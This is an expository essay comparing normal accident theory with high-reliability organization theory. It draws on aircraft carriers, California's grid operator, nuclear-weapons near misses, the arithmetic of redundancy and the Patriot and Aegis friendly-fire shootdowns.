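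Preoccupation with failure means treating every lapse or near miss as information about the health of the whole system. When a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported a lost tool, the ship grounded all its aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation. Reporting and fixing small failures early leaves fewer to combine into a normal accident. An engineer shows the same preoccupation by treating a refinery pump's repeated breakdowns as a warning instead of just replacing the pump again. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a hand-out from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes this attitude, in which people assume "that each day will be a bad day", as hard to keep up.

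People report failures only if they expect to be treated decently. The 1999 paper cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because they were more open about them. Error counts are therefore hard to interpret, since a low count can come from a safe organization or from one where people are afraid to report errors.

The second process is reluctance to simplify, which means keeping several interpretations open and checking them. On the carriers, officers from many units negotiated the next day's flight plan. Each resisted demands that would endanger their own unit, and they went to a superior only when they deadlocked, which was rare. A mistaken assumption is less likely to go uncorrected if several people have reason to challenge it. At Three Mile Island, the mistaken belief about the relief valve persisted until a newcomer questioned it.

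Sensitivity to operations is a shared, constantly updated picture of what is happening now. The carrier's crew maintains it by talking over the ship's communication nets. Each instrument shows only part of the picture, so a dozen people comparing what they see are more likely to notice a discrepancy while there is still time to act.

Organizations with a commitment to resilience accept that some failures will get past every precaution, and prepare to contain them. When trouble starts, people with relevant knowledge form an informal group and disband once they have solved the problem. This practice is the most direct response to Perrow's claim that nobody can train for an unforeseen combination of failures. The group does not need to have foreseen the combination, as long as its members know enough between them to work out what is happening.

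The last process, deference to expertise, gives a decision to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank. Weick and colleagues first called it "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it in a later book. The clearest example is the sailor who may stop flight operations, because sending the question up the chain of command would take time and lose details. On the Macondo rig, the engineer beside the disconnect switch had the knowledge to act but waited for permission. Deference works only if junior people feel free to say what they have noticed.

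Weick and colleagues claimed that these processes counteract complexity and tight coupling, the two properties Perrow feared. They argued that people who watch a complex system closely understand more of it, and that people who feel entitled to interrupt it loosen its coupling. The claim about complexity fits Perrow's own definition, in which complexity depends partly on what the operators can grasp. The claim about coupling holds only if the system can physically be paused, and a crew willing to interrupt a chemical reaction may have no way to do so.

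The evidence that the five processes cause reliability is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Networked reliability*, de Bruijne writes that the research on these organizations is descriptive and falls short of a causal theory, and that the researchers insisted there were no recipes. Bourrier quotes Rochlin on the Berkeley project: "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there". It was mostly later users who turned the findings into a programme for other organizations to follow.

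*Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story in which an inspecting officer asked what one step in a gun drill was for, and nobody knew. A First World War veteran eventually recognized that a soldier was holding the horses, a step that had stayed in the drill after the horses were gone. Reliable organizations probably have steps like this too, so an observer who lists everything they do may copy some that no longer serve a purpose.

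*High reliability organizations* suggests assessing an organization on the five processes before it has a serious failure. Doing this for many organizations, then waiting to see which ones failed, would be a fair test that avoids the circularity in Perrow's chart.

### The California control room

The early cases were mostly single organizations that controlled their own equipment. *High Reliability Management* (2008), by Paul Schulman, who had worked with the Berkeley group, and Emery Roe, examines how the control room of the California Independent System Operator (ISO) kept electricity flowing. The ISO was created when California broke up its electricity monopolies. It ran the high-voltage grid, but other companies owned power stations.

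Managers of a nuclear plant try to hold conditions constant so that the same procedures always work. Guards keep outsiders away, and the plant supplies a steady output whatever the demand. A grid operator can't control the weather, a distant fire or how many people turn on their air conditioning. The ISO's operators had to constantly change what they did to keep the electricity supply steady.

How grid operators worked depended on how volatile the grid was and how many options they had, such as starting reserve generators or routing power through other lines.

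| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable grid** | Just-in-case: explore options before they are needed | Just-this-way: impose one emergency plan on everybody |
| **Volatile grid** | Just-in-time: invent or combine solutions as events unfold | Just-for-now: make quick fixes to keep the system going |

On a mild day with plenty of generators in reserve, the operators could work in just-in-case mode. If a heatwave arrived and a line failed, they moved to just-in-time, where they still had several possible solutions. As the reserves ran out, they fell back on just-for-now, the riskiest mode, in which fixing one problem left them with few resources for the next. They could escape by moving to just-this-way, which meant declaring an emergency and ordering every company on the grid to follow a single plan. This left everyone with little choice but stabilized the system, which is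 why just-this-way belongs in the stable row.

Under the modes, a crisis also starts earlier than the public thinks. It starts when operators can no longer recognize what is happening or have run out of things to try, which may be hours before the power goes off and customers notice.

The California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 severely tested the ISO, the state's grid operator. *Systems that Should Have Failed*, by de Bruijne and van Eeten, reports that reserves fell low enough for the ISO to declare its most serious level of emergency on 125 days, but that rolling blackouts happened on only eight days, for 27 hours in total. The power cut off amounted to no more than an hour's supply for the state's homes, which was within the utilities' normal range before the break-up. High-voltage lines overloaded more often, however, so the ISO was keeping supply reliable with less margin before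 failure.

De Bruijne and van Eeten concluded that both theories needed changing for networks of companies. Both theories would have predicted worse service after the break-up, but the operators coped by improvising, experimenting on the live system and making informal deals with other companies. None of these would be considered good practice in a nuclear plant.

Software then took over some of the judgements that operators had made. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk at NASA, Schulman (2015) described two changes at the ISO. The first was software introduced in 2004 that calculated, every five minutes, the cheapest way to balance supply and demand. Its early mistakes were obvious, including an instruction for five million megawatts, roughly a hundred times California's peak demand. Later mistakes were harder to spot, and the operators could no longer understand why it gave some instructions.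 They learned to enter deliberately skewed demand forecasts to get sensible answers, and the software's engineers used these workarounds to improve it.

The second system was much larger, with about 3,000 pricing points, and the ISO introduced it all at once. Its rules included contingencies the operators had developed and were meant to replace much of their judgement. One operator complained that it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system". It removed spare capacity that the operators had relied on when something went wrong. They also said that a one-megawatt difference, too small for them to detect, now mattered, and that the system took up attention it was supposed to free.

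These are operators' complaints about a difficult introduction, and Schulman's slides give no figures for outages before and after. But the complaints describe a clear mechanism, in which software that minimizes cost can routinely remove slack. Schulman thought automation improved reliability where a few variables needed fast control and the system varied little, but endangered it where there were many variables and predicting the system took experience.

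### Conditions the cases shared

Researchers never agreed on which conditions made these organizations reliable, or how many there were. De Bruijne reviewed the literature and listed nine, some of them overlapping. Five features of the setting recur in the early cases, though each has exceptions.

Schulman describes the classic high-reliability organization as having near-complete formal knowledge of how its technology behaves, so that people can analyse most situations in advance. On aircraft carriers, this knowledge was spread among thousands of people. A computer system installed on the *Carl Vinson* would have needed almost complete information about every operation aboard. Much of that information existed only in what the crew did, and the researchers concluded that collecting it was nearly impossible without a special effort.

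The technology was also fairly stable. Air traffic control rarely changed its equipment. Carrier crews still logged radar data with grease pencils and set the cable indicators by hand, and the Navy adopted a new method only after some unit had shown in the field that it was better. Crews had to learn larger changes at sea, such as the move from propellers to jets after 1946.

Frequent practice is the best supported of the five. A carrier handles 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment, and the crew spends many weeks beforehand building up from single aircraft to full operations. When the Navy cut this preparation by two weeks on one ship to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. Only the length of preparation was supposed to have changed, so this is closer to an experiment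 than most of their observations. But this evidence concerns routine operations, and no crew can practise for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined.

The organizations also had ample resources. De Bruijne notes that most of the classic cases developed as public bodies or protected monopolies, with enough money and little competition. They could afford long training and duplicate checks that an efficiency expert would have cut. Aircraft carriers had the money but not the space, so they relied on people who knew two jobs. The California ISO lost much of this protection and kept its service reliable with thinner margins.

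Finally, safety ranked near the top of these organizations' goals. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least five miles apart even though closer spacing would let more of them fly. On the carriers, crews tried to work faster only within the limits of safety and reliability. But Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that in wartime a navy accepts more risk to get its ships into action. They also thought the Navy's "can-do" culture made officers slow to admit that a ship wasn't ready, even in peacetime.

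## The dispute between the two theories, 1993 to 2009

For most of a decade the two schools seldom had to explain the same facts, because Perrow studied accidents and the Berkeley researchers studied organizations that rarely had them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked which theory better explained the American military's record with nuclear weapons.

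### Nuclear weapons as a test case

Sagan first restated each theory as a list of claims that contradict the other theory. *High reliability organizations* reproduces the comparison, which is roughly as follows.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Complex, tightly coupled systems will have them |
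| Safety | The first priority | One of several competing goals |
| Backups | Make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk |
| Decisions | People on the spot can make them, guided by a shared culture | Complexity needs local decisions and tight coupling needs central ones |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations reliable | Nobody can practise for what nobody has imagined |
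| Learning | Organizations learn by trial and error | Blame and false reporting spoil the lessons |

Before Sagan examined the archives, the record on nuclear weapons seemed to favour high-reliability theory over Perrow's normal accident theory, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. The people in charge had every reason to avoid an accident, since they might die in it. They had plenty of money, constant training and a disciplined workforce that lived largely apart from civilian life. If the practices that the Berkeley group admired could prevent accidents anywhere, they should have worked here.

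Robertson's review of Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, published under the same title, lists the episodes Sagan used, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the work of the early-warning command NORAD, and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, with American forces on high alert, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The sabotage alarm went out to other bases. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, which draws on an interview with Sagan, explains that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin instead set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

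Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m., but nothing exploded. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, a tape simulating an attack was playing when a satellite appeared on the instruments. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, publishes a list of such mishaps, which follows Sagan where accounts differ and includes two further failures. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites had other work during the crisis, and the overlapping radars that should have checked the reading were not running.

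This closely fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The test tape, the satellite, the missing notice and the idle radar were each harmless alone, and nobody had planned for them to occur together. The alert contributed to the trouble by taking the satellite office away from its usual job.

Sagan's chapter on redundancy describes a backup system that could have started a war. On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with all three early-warning radar sites at once. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, so an attack seemed more likely than a coincidence, and bomber crews started their engines. But every line ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 bomber was flying near Thule, the radar site in Greenland, and its crew radioed the base and confirmed that nobody had attacked it.

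The Air Force kept a bomber near Thule to help rule out false alarms of an attack on the base. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the one on duty, and the crew bailed out. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away with its hydrogen bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists records that the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and contaminated the area, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, headquarters would have lost the bomber and the radio link to the base, and received a warning from the sensors that detected nuclear blasts. A Soviet attack on Thule would have looked the same, so the bomber would have caused a convincing false alarm.

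That argument needs an explosion that the bombs' designers had worked to prevent, so it shows a possible path to disaster but gives little evidence of how likely that path was. The evidence on learning is firmer. On 9 November 1979, NORAD had another false warning of a Soviet attack, again caused by an exercise tape, this time on one of its computers. Worn-out computer chips caused more false warnings the next year. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would stop them getting out of control. The first claim resembles normal accident theory, and the second resembles high-reliability theory.

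Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes his closing verdict that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence. The government wanted its forces to be able to strike at any moment and never to have a serious accident, but these demands conflicted because the slack that makes a weapon safe also makes it slower to use.

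Leveson and colleagues object to Sagan's verdict because the same near misses can be taken as evidence of luck or of sturdy defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in most incidents only one or two safeguards failed. B-52s flew some 20 million miles on alert around the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. Sagan searched the archives for close calls, much as the Berkeley group had searched for successes, and neither method yields an accident rate.

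Counting how many safeguards failed in each incident would help estimate the risk of disaster. Suppose the archives held 100 incidents in which one safeguard failed, ten in which two failed and one in which three failed. If a disaster needed five failures, it would happen about once in 100 such histories. This extrapolation assumes that safeguards fail independently, but in 1961 a single overheated motor cut every communication line.

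### The exchange of 1994

In December 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* printed a set of responses to Sagan's book. Perrow was delighted with the book, and Princeton University Press still advertises it with his remark that Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity". La Porte objected in his comment, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that Sagan had built an optimistic theory out of research whose claims were more modest.

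La Porte and Rochlin then argued in a joint reply to Perrow that the two theories had never been rivals. They said that Perrow had asked why some technologies are prone to disaster, while they had asked how a few organizations run hazardous technologies with so few errors, and that they had not promised those organizations could do so forever. *The beginnings of HRO research* supports their account of the original aim, which was to learn whether any high-risk organizations worked nearly without error and, if so, how they prevented errors. La Porte even thought Perrow's case studies could correct the wishful thinking of officials who direct systems they don't really run.

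The reply that the two theories were never rivals is right about inevitability, because a disaster that is almost certain somewhere in an industry can still be unlikely at any one plant. But the theories make conflicting factual claims about what changes the yearly chance of a disaster. The Berkeley researchers thought that backups and flexible authority had greatly reduced it. Perrow thought that backups could increase it, and that one organization could hardly combine centralized and decentralized authority. The disagreement widened in 1999, when Weick and colleagues went beyond describing a few well-run organizations and wrote that mindful organizations counteract the complexity and coupling themselves. The reply therefore fits the Berkeley group's original questions better than it fits the theory that others built on the group's answers.

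In his contribution to the exchange, Sagan argued for a more political theory of reliability. The people who run a hazardous system can have strong reasons not to report its near misses, and outsiders can't learn from unreported incidents.

### The arithmetic of backups

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the engineering case for redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

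Redundancy also lets engineers calculate failure rates that are too low to test. US regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is about 114,000 years, and no laboratory can run a test that long. But if two parts fail independently, an engineer can multiply their failure rates, so a system made from two fairly ordinary parts can be very reliable on paper.

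Suppose a hazardous step has two checks, each of which misses a fault once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both miss it once in a million uses. But if one in ten of each check's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a wrong manual that both inspectors read, both fail about once in 10,000 uses, which is 100 times as often.

| Number of checks | All failures independent | One failure in ten has a shared cause |
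|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

As the bottom row shows, a third check is nearly worthless because the shared cause disables it too. Cutting the shared failures from one in ten to one in a hundred would make the two-check system roughly nine times safer. The same calculation applies to two AI models that make the same mistakes.

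Failures with a shared cause do occur in practice. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. Downer notes that the industry had thought losing all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight. Its guidance computer and an identical backup had shut down within milliseconds of each other because both met a number too large for them to handle. Identical copies protect against wear and random faults, but not against a mistake in the design they share.

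Backups also need a device to manage them. When an airliner's engine fails, this device has to detect the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up the lost thrust. It can fail too, and giving it a backup would require another device to choose between the two, which could also fail, so the system always depends on at least one device that has no backup.

Sagan took the argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper on whether nuclear sites would be safer with more guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes it at length. Sagan argued that extra parts can make a system less safe than it was before, and used jet engines to show how. Each engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of that destructive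 sort. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, and any one engine is enough to fly on, the results are these:

| Engines | Flights in 10,000 that lose all power |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| Two | 8 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four | 16 |

A second engine helps slightly, but a third does harm, because each added engine is one more that can explode and damage the others. Backups do harm whenever one can make the others fail in this way. If they only share an outside cause of failure, as the two inspectors did when they read the same wrong manual, the extra ones are merely wasted. Boeing made a calculation of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777.

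Sagan's other two mechanisms concern people. Guards, unlike pumps, may slacken when they know that others are on watch. People who feel protected may also take more risks. For example, parents left aspirin bottles with childproof caps outside the medicine cabinet, and more children poisoned themselves. Sagan explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the same way. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber ring sealing a joint. Four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that a second ring backed up the first, but the cold stiffened both rings.

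The testimony about the second ring is good evidence that the backup swayed the decision, but it can't show that the backup was the main reason. Other scholars have given more weight to schedule pressure or to NASA's habit of accepting small departures from the design.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted all of this as a warning but disputed the numbers. In Sagan's model of slackening guards, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each added guard lowers every guard's success rate by 15 percentage points. The best force is then two guards, who stop 84%, and six guards are useless. Bunn instead had each added guard lower the rate by 15% of its current value. Five guards then stop about 92%, and the force's performance never drops to zero. With a 5% loss, a larger force stops nearly everything. No public data showed which curve was correct, although Bunn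 pointed out that mock attacks on nuclear plants could supply some. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

Leveson and colleagues thought the two camps were arguing about different kinds of systems. The Berkeley group had seen backups in loosely coupled systems, where they work well against random breakdowns, while Perrow worried about complex, tightly coupled systems, where they do little against design errors. Leveson and colleagues also thought both sides gave backups too much attention. Designers can instead make a system simpler, for example by replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one or shaping two connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong one.

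### Counting accidents in refineries

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of stories. Wolf (2001), in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, tested the theory statistically. Refineries suit such a test because plants that do similar work differ greatly in how many processes they connect. Wolf scored complexity by estimating how many different states a plant's linked processes could be in. More complex plants had more accidental chemical releases large enough for the law to require a report, as Perrow would expect.

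Coupling is harder to score. In a follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) used a refinery's available resources as a stand-in, reasoning that a plant with more to spare has more slack. Across 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, resources and reliability were related at a significance level of .01, meaning that a link at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in a hundred if there were no connection.

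The refinery findings support Perrow's theory less strongly than "validated" suggests. A more complex refinery usually has more pipes, valves and seals, and so more places to leak. Many of those leaks will be component failure accidents, which Perrow's theory was not about. A fair test would sort the releases by cause and count only those in which several failures interacted. The finding on resources is weak support because high-reliability theory also predicts it. Ample money was one of the conditions the Berkeley cases had in common, and a refinery with money can train its staff and repair its pumps whether or not its processes are tightly linked. Refineries also all fall in much the same part of Perrow's chart, so comparing them provides little evidence about how they differ from dams or universities.

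Still, it was an attempt to score the system separately from its accidents, which Perrow had admitted he couldn't guarantee doing. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, took up the same problem for the computers that control mining machinery, noting that critics faulted the theory for vague definitions and for lacking a way to quantify complexity.

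### The engineers' critique

The most damaging criticism of either theory came in a 2009 paper that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll. They argued that Perrow's chart makes wrong predictions. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and airliners very rarely crash. Mining, which Perrow rated much lower, has killed many people.

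Part of this criticism is mistaken. Perrow's chart was about system accidents, and he thought most accidents were of the ordinary kind, so a high death toll in mining does not contradict him. The paper also cites refineries and chemical plants as examples of manufacturing that the chart wrongly rates as safe, although Perrow had put chemical plants in the same corner as reactors. But nobody had counted system accidents industry by industry, and without that count the chart can't be tested against data.

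Leveson and colleagues' objection about hazards is better. Perrow regarded processes that transform materials as riskier than ones that assemble parts, and then had to explain why bakeries are harmless. Leveson and colleagues answer that a bakery is safe, however complex its workings, because it contains nothing that can explode or poison a town. Complexity and coupling affect how likely a system is to go out of control, but how bad that would be depends on the energy or poison inside it, which Perrow's chart leaves out.

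They also thought Perrow had treated design choices as facts of nature. Engineers cannot change the properties of a nuclear reaction, but people choose how to design the plant around it. They argued that American reactors resembled each other largely because policy had favoured one basic design. Perrow called spacecraft tightly coupled, but their designers are conservative and prefer loose coupling. Engineers couple parts tightly because it is cheaper or improves performance, and they can choose not to. Dulac and colleagues add that designers can limit the damage from accidents without foreseeing every one, just as a ship carries lifeboats even though nobody has listed all the ways it might sink.

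Perrow would have agreed with much of this, since he had recommended looser links himself. But he doubted that owners would pay for them.

The high-reliability researchers receive harsher criticism. They used air traffic control as their main example of a complex, tightly coupled system that worked. Leveson and colleagues reply that it works because its designers removed the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors that hardly affect each other, limiting how aircraft pass between them, and reserving separate airspace for different kinds of flying. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of such systems supports Perrow. They also quote La Porte and Consolini's remark that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By Perrow's definition, a system that its operators understand almost completely is not very complex.

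This argument is nearly decisive, but it has one gap. The critics list the Berkeley cases as aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews. They leave out the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which by any reading is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered most dangerous. Diablo Canyon had no serious accident, but Perrow would also expect that of a single plant.

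Dulac and colleagues also criticize the test for high reliability that Roberts proposed, which an organization passes if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A plant that could fail at any second has about 31 million chances to fail each year, so it could have a disaster every day and still pass. They want to measure accidents per landing or per hour instead, and by that measure aircraft carriers do rather poorly.

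Reliability is also different from safety. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, was lost even though its legs and software worked as specified. The distinction applies to organizations too. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station. Working reliably towards that deadline did not in itself make the shuttle safer.

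The most practical part of the critique concerns a sailor's authority to stop flight operations on an aircraft carrier. High-reliability researchers took this as evidence that authority should move to the person who sees the problem. Leveson and colleagues observe that the sailor can call off a landing but can't order one. Calling one off is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty, but it may not be safe at a busy airport. Pilots who were right about their own runway have abandoned a landing and come too close to aircraft they could not see taking off from a crossing runway.

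So a local right to stop is safe only where stopping leads to a safe state, or where the person stopping can see enough of the whole system to know what else will happen. Otherwise designers have to change the system, for instance by changing the take-off procedures. In the payment service, halting everything would be a safe response to double charging but a poor one to a slow server, because the shops fear losing the service.

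### Bringing in time

Also in 2009, in the journal *Human Relations*, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed a way to reconcile the two theories. They thought both sides had neglected time. They started from the psychologist James Reason's model, which pictures an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that move about, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Given enough time they will line up, which is Perrow's point. But if that is likely to take longer than the life of the plant, they argued, inevitability makes no practical difference.

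The more interesting part of their proposal concerns what happens during the wait. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had argued in the 1970s that disasters incubate for years while people get used to warning signs. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, used the term "practical drift" for one form of this, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. He studied an accident in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The helicopter crews and the fighter crews had each adapted the rules to suit their own work, which did no harm as long as they kept apart. When they met, each side's safety depended on the other following rules that neither fully followed any more.

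Shrivastava and colleagues placed the two theories in a sequence. At first an organization works as designed, its trained people can manage its complexity, and high-reliability theory explains why small failures stay small. A good record then makes people relax, and practice drifts from the design. The parts of the organization lose touch with one another, which loosens the system and usually does no harm. Then a crisis or special operation suddenly requires them to work closely together again. Nobody understands how the system now works, and the result is the kind of accident Perrow described.

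This account of how safe organizations decay is convincing, and it fits Three Mile Island, where staff had grown used to a hot drain pipe over several weeks. But it has a serious fault as a way of settling the dispute. An organization that has no accident is taken to have had working practices, while one that has an accident is taken to have drifted and no longer been a high-reliability organization at the time. Because the presence or absence of an accident decides which theory applies, no event could count against either one.

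Two commitments would make the dispute testable. Researchers would have to measure drift before any accident, for example by having inspectors compare what crews do with what the manual says. A disaster caused by unexpected interactions between failures, in a crew with almost no drift, would then count against the high-reliability account. A drifting crew that handled a sudden crisis without trouble would count against the reconciliation. Defenders of Perrow would also have to state the minimum yearly chance of an accident that his argument needs. If they said 1 in 1,000 for each plant, there would be only a 5% chance of going 3,000 plant-years without an accident, and a critic could fairly say after such a record that the theory had failed.

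In 2003, Cooke had suggested a simpler way to bridge the two theories by building systems for reporting and learning from small incidents. This makes sense under either theory, so managers can act on it even though it doesn't settle the dispute.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the dispute was over vocabulary. "Accidents are inevitable" and "accidents can be prevented" can both be true, because the first describes an industry over centuries and the second a single organization over a working lifetime. Air traffic control is tightly coupled if the term refers to the aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, but loosely coupled if it refers to the rules that keep them miles apart. If "reliable" is used to mean "safe", the claim that reliable organizations are safe is true by definition.

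The two sides ended up closer on some matters of fact than they sounded. A single cause can disable both a component and its backup, which limits how much backups help, and anyone who multiplies failure rates first has to justify assuming that the failures are independent. Engineers partly choose how tightly a system is coupled. Perrow had never denied that good practice prevents a great many component failures.

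The open question is how much good practice can lower the chance of a system accident in a system that really is both complex and tightly coupled. Evidence from aircraft carriers and air traffic control can't settle this, because both are less tightly coupled than they appear. Wolf's refineries differed in complexity and financial resources, but the published test did not measure how their crews worked. A better comparison would use plants of the same design, such as sister reactors under different owners, score their practices in advance, and count how many safeguards failed in each later incident. This would take years, and the owners would have to share records that they have good reasons to keep private.

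## From automated weapons and markets to the first arguments about AI, 1988 to 2023

The US Army and the US Navy come close to providing the comparison that the dispute lacked, between similar machines run by different organizations. Both have air defences that can identify a target and fire at it without a human order. The Army's system, Patriot, launches missiles from the ground, and the Navy's, Aegis, protects ships. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake.

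### Patriot and Aegis

The two systems have almost the same settings, which run roughly from least to most automatic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) matches the settings of one system to those of the other.

| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each aircraft or missile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The machine identifies it | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
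| The machine picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| The machine fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

Engineers adapted the automatic mode of the Patriot air-defense system from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when it entered service in 1984, the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

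That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Over the same years the Army cut crews' training and let their experience fall. Hawley had warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003.

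In March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly failed, as it often had in training exercises. The battery was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and the operator, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts three separate safeguards that had to fail, the last being the human operator. An Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

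Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which, in Hawley's account, its seeker had found while searching for the missile.

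This second shootdown closely fits Perrow's idea of a system accident. Radar interference, a mode setting, an ordinary order and a passing aircraft combined in a way nobody had foreseen. The standby rule, meant to prevent a repeat of the first accident, had changed what the order did. The Tornado's loss fits less well, because tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, and nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

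Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is a rate of 18%. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, includes the F-16 and counts three in 12. The rate per opportunity was tiny, however, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a war with 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Scharre points out that with so many encounters, an error rate that looks safe on paper can still lead to many wrongful attacks. A system that wrongly attacks one friendly aircraft in every 10,000 encounters would attack 200 in two million.

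The Navy was more cautious than the Army about the same automation. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the machine and the Navy as biased towards the person.

In the deadliest mistake, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

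Kahn and colleagues conclude that teaching people to be sceptical of a machine does not remove the risk. The manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, which weakens this point. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites a book by Scharre for the claim that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes*. If so, the Navy may have learned some of its caution from the accident. The manual also instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not identified itself, so favouring human judgement over the machine does not always mean holding fire.

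The comparison slightly favours high-reliability theory. Two organizations with nearly the same machine chose different training and default settings, and the Army's choices clearly contributed to the Tornado's loss. The comparison supports little beyond that, because Patriot crews in 2003 had to watch for ballistic missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying, and Kahn and colleagues do not count how often Aegis crews faced the same conditions.

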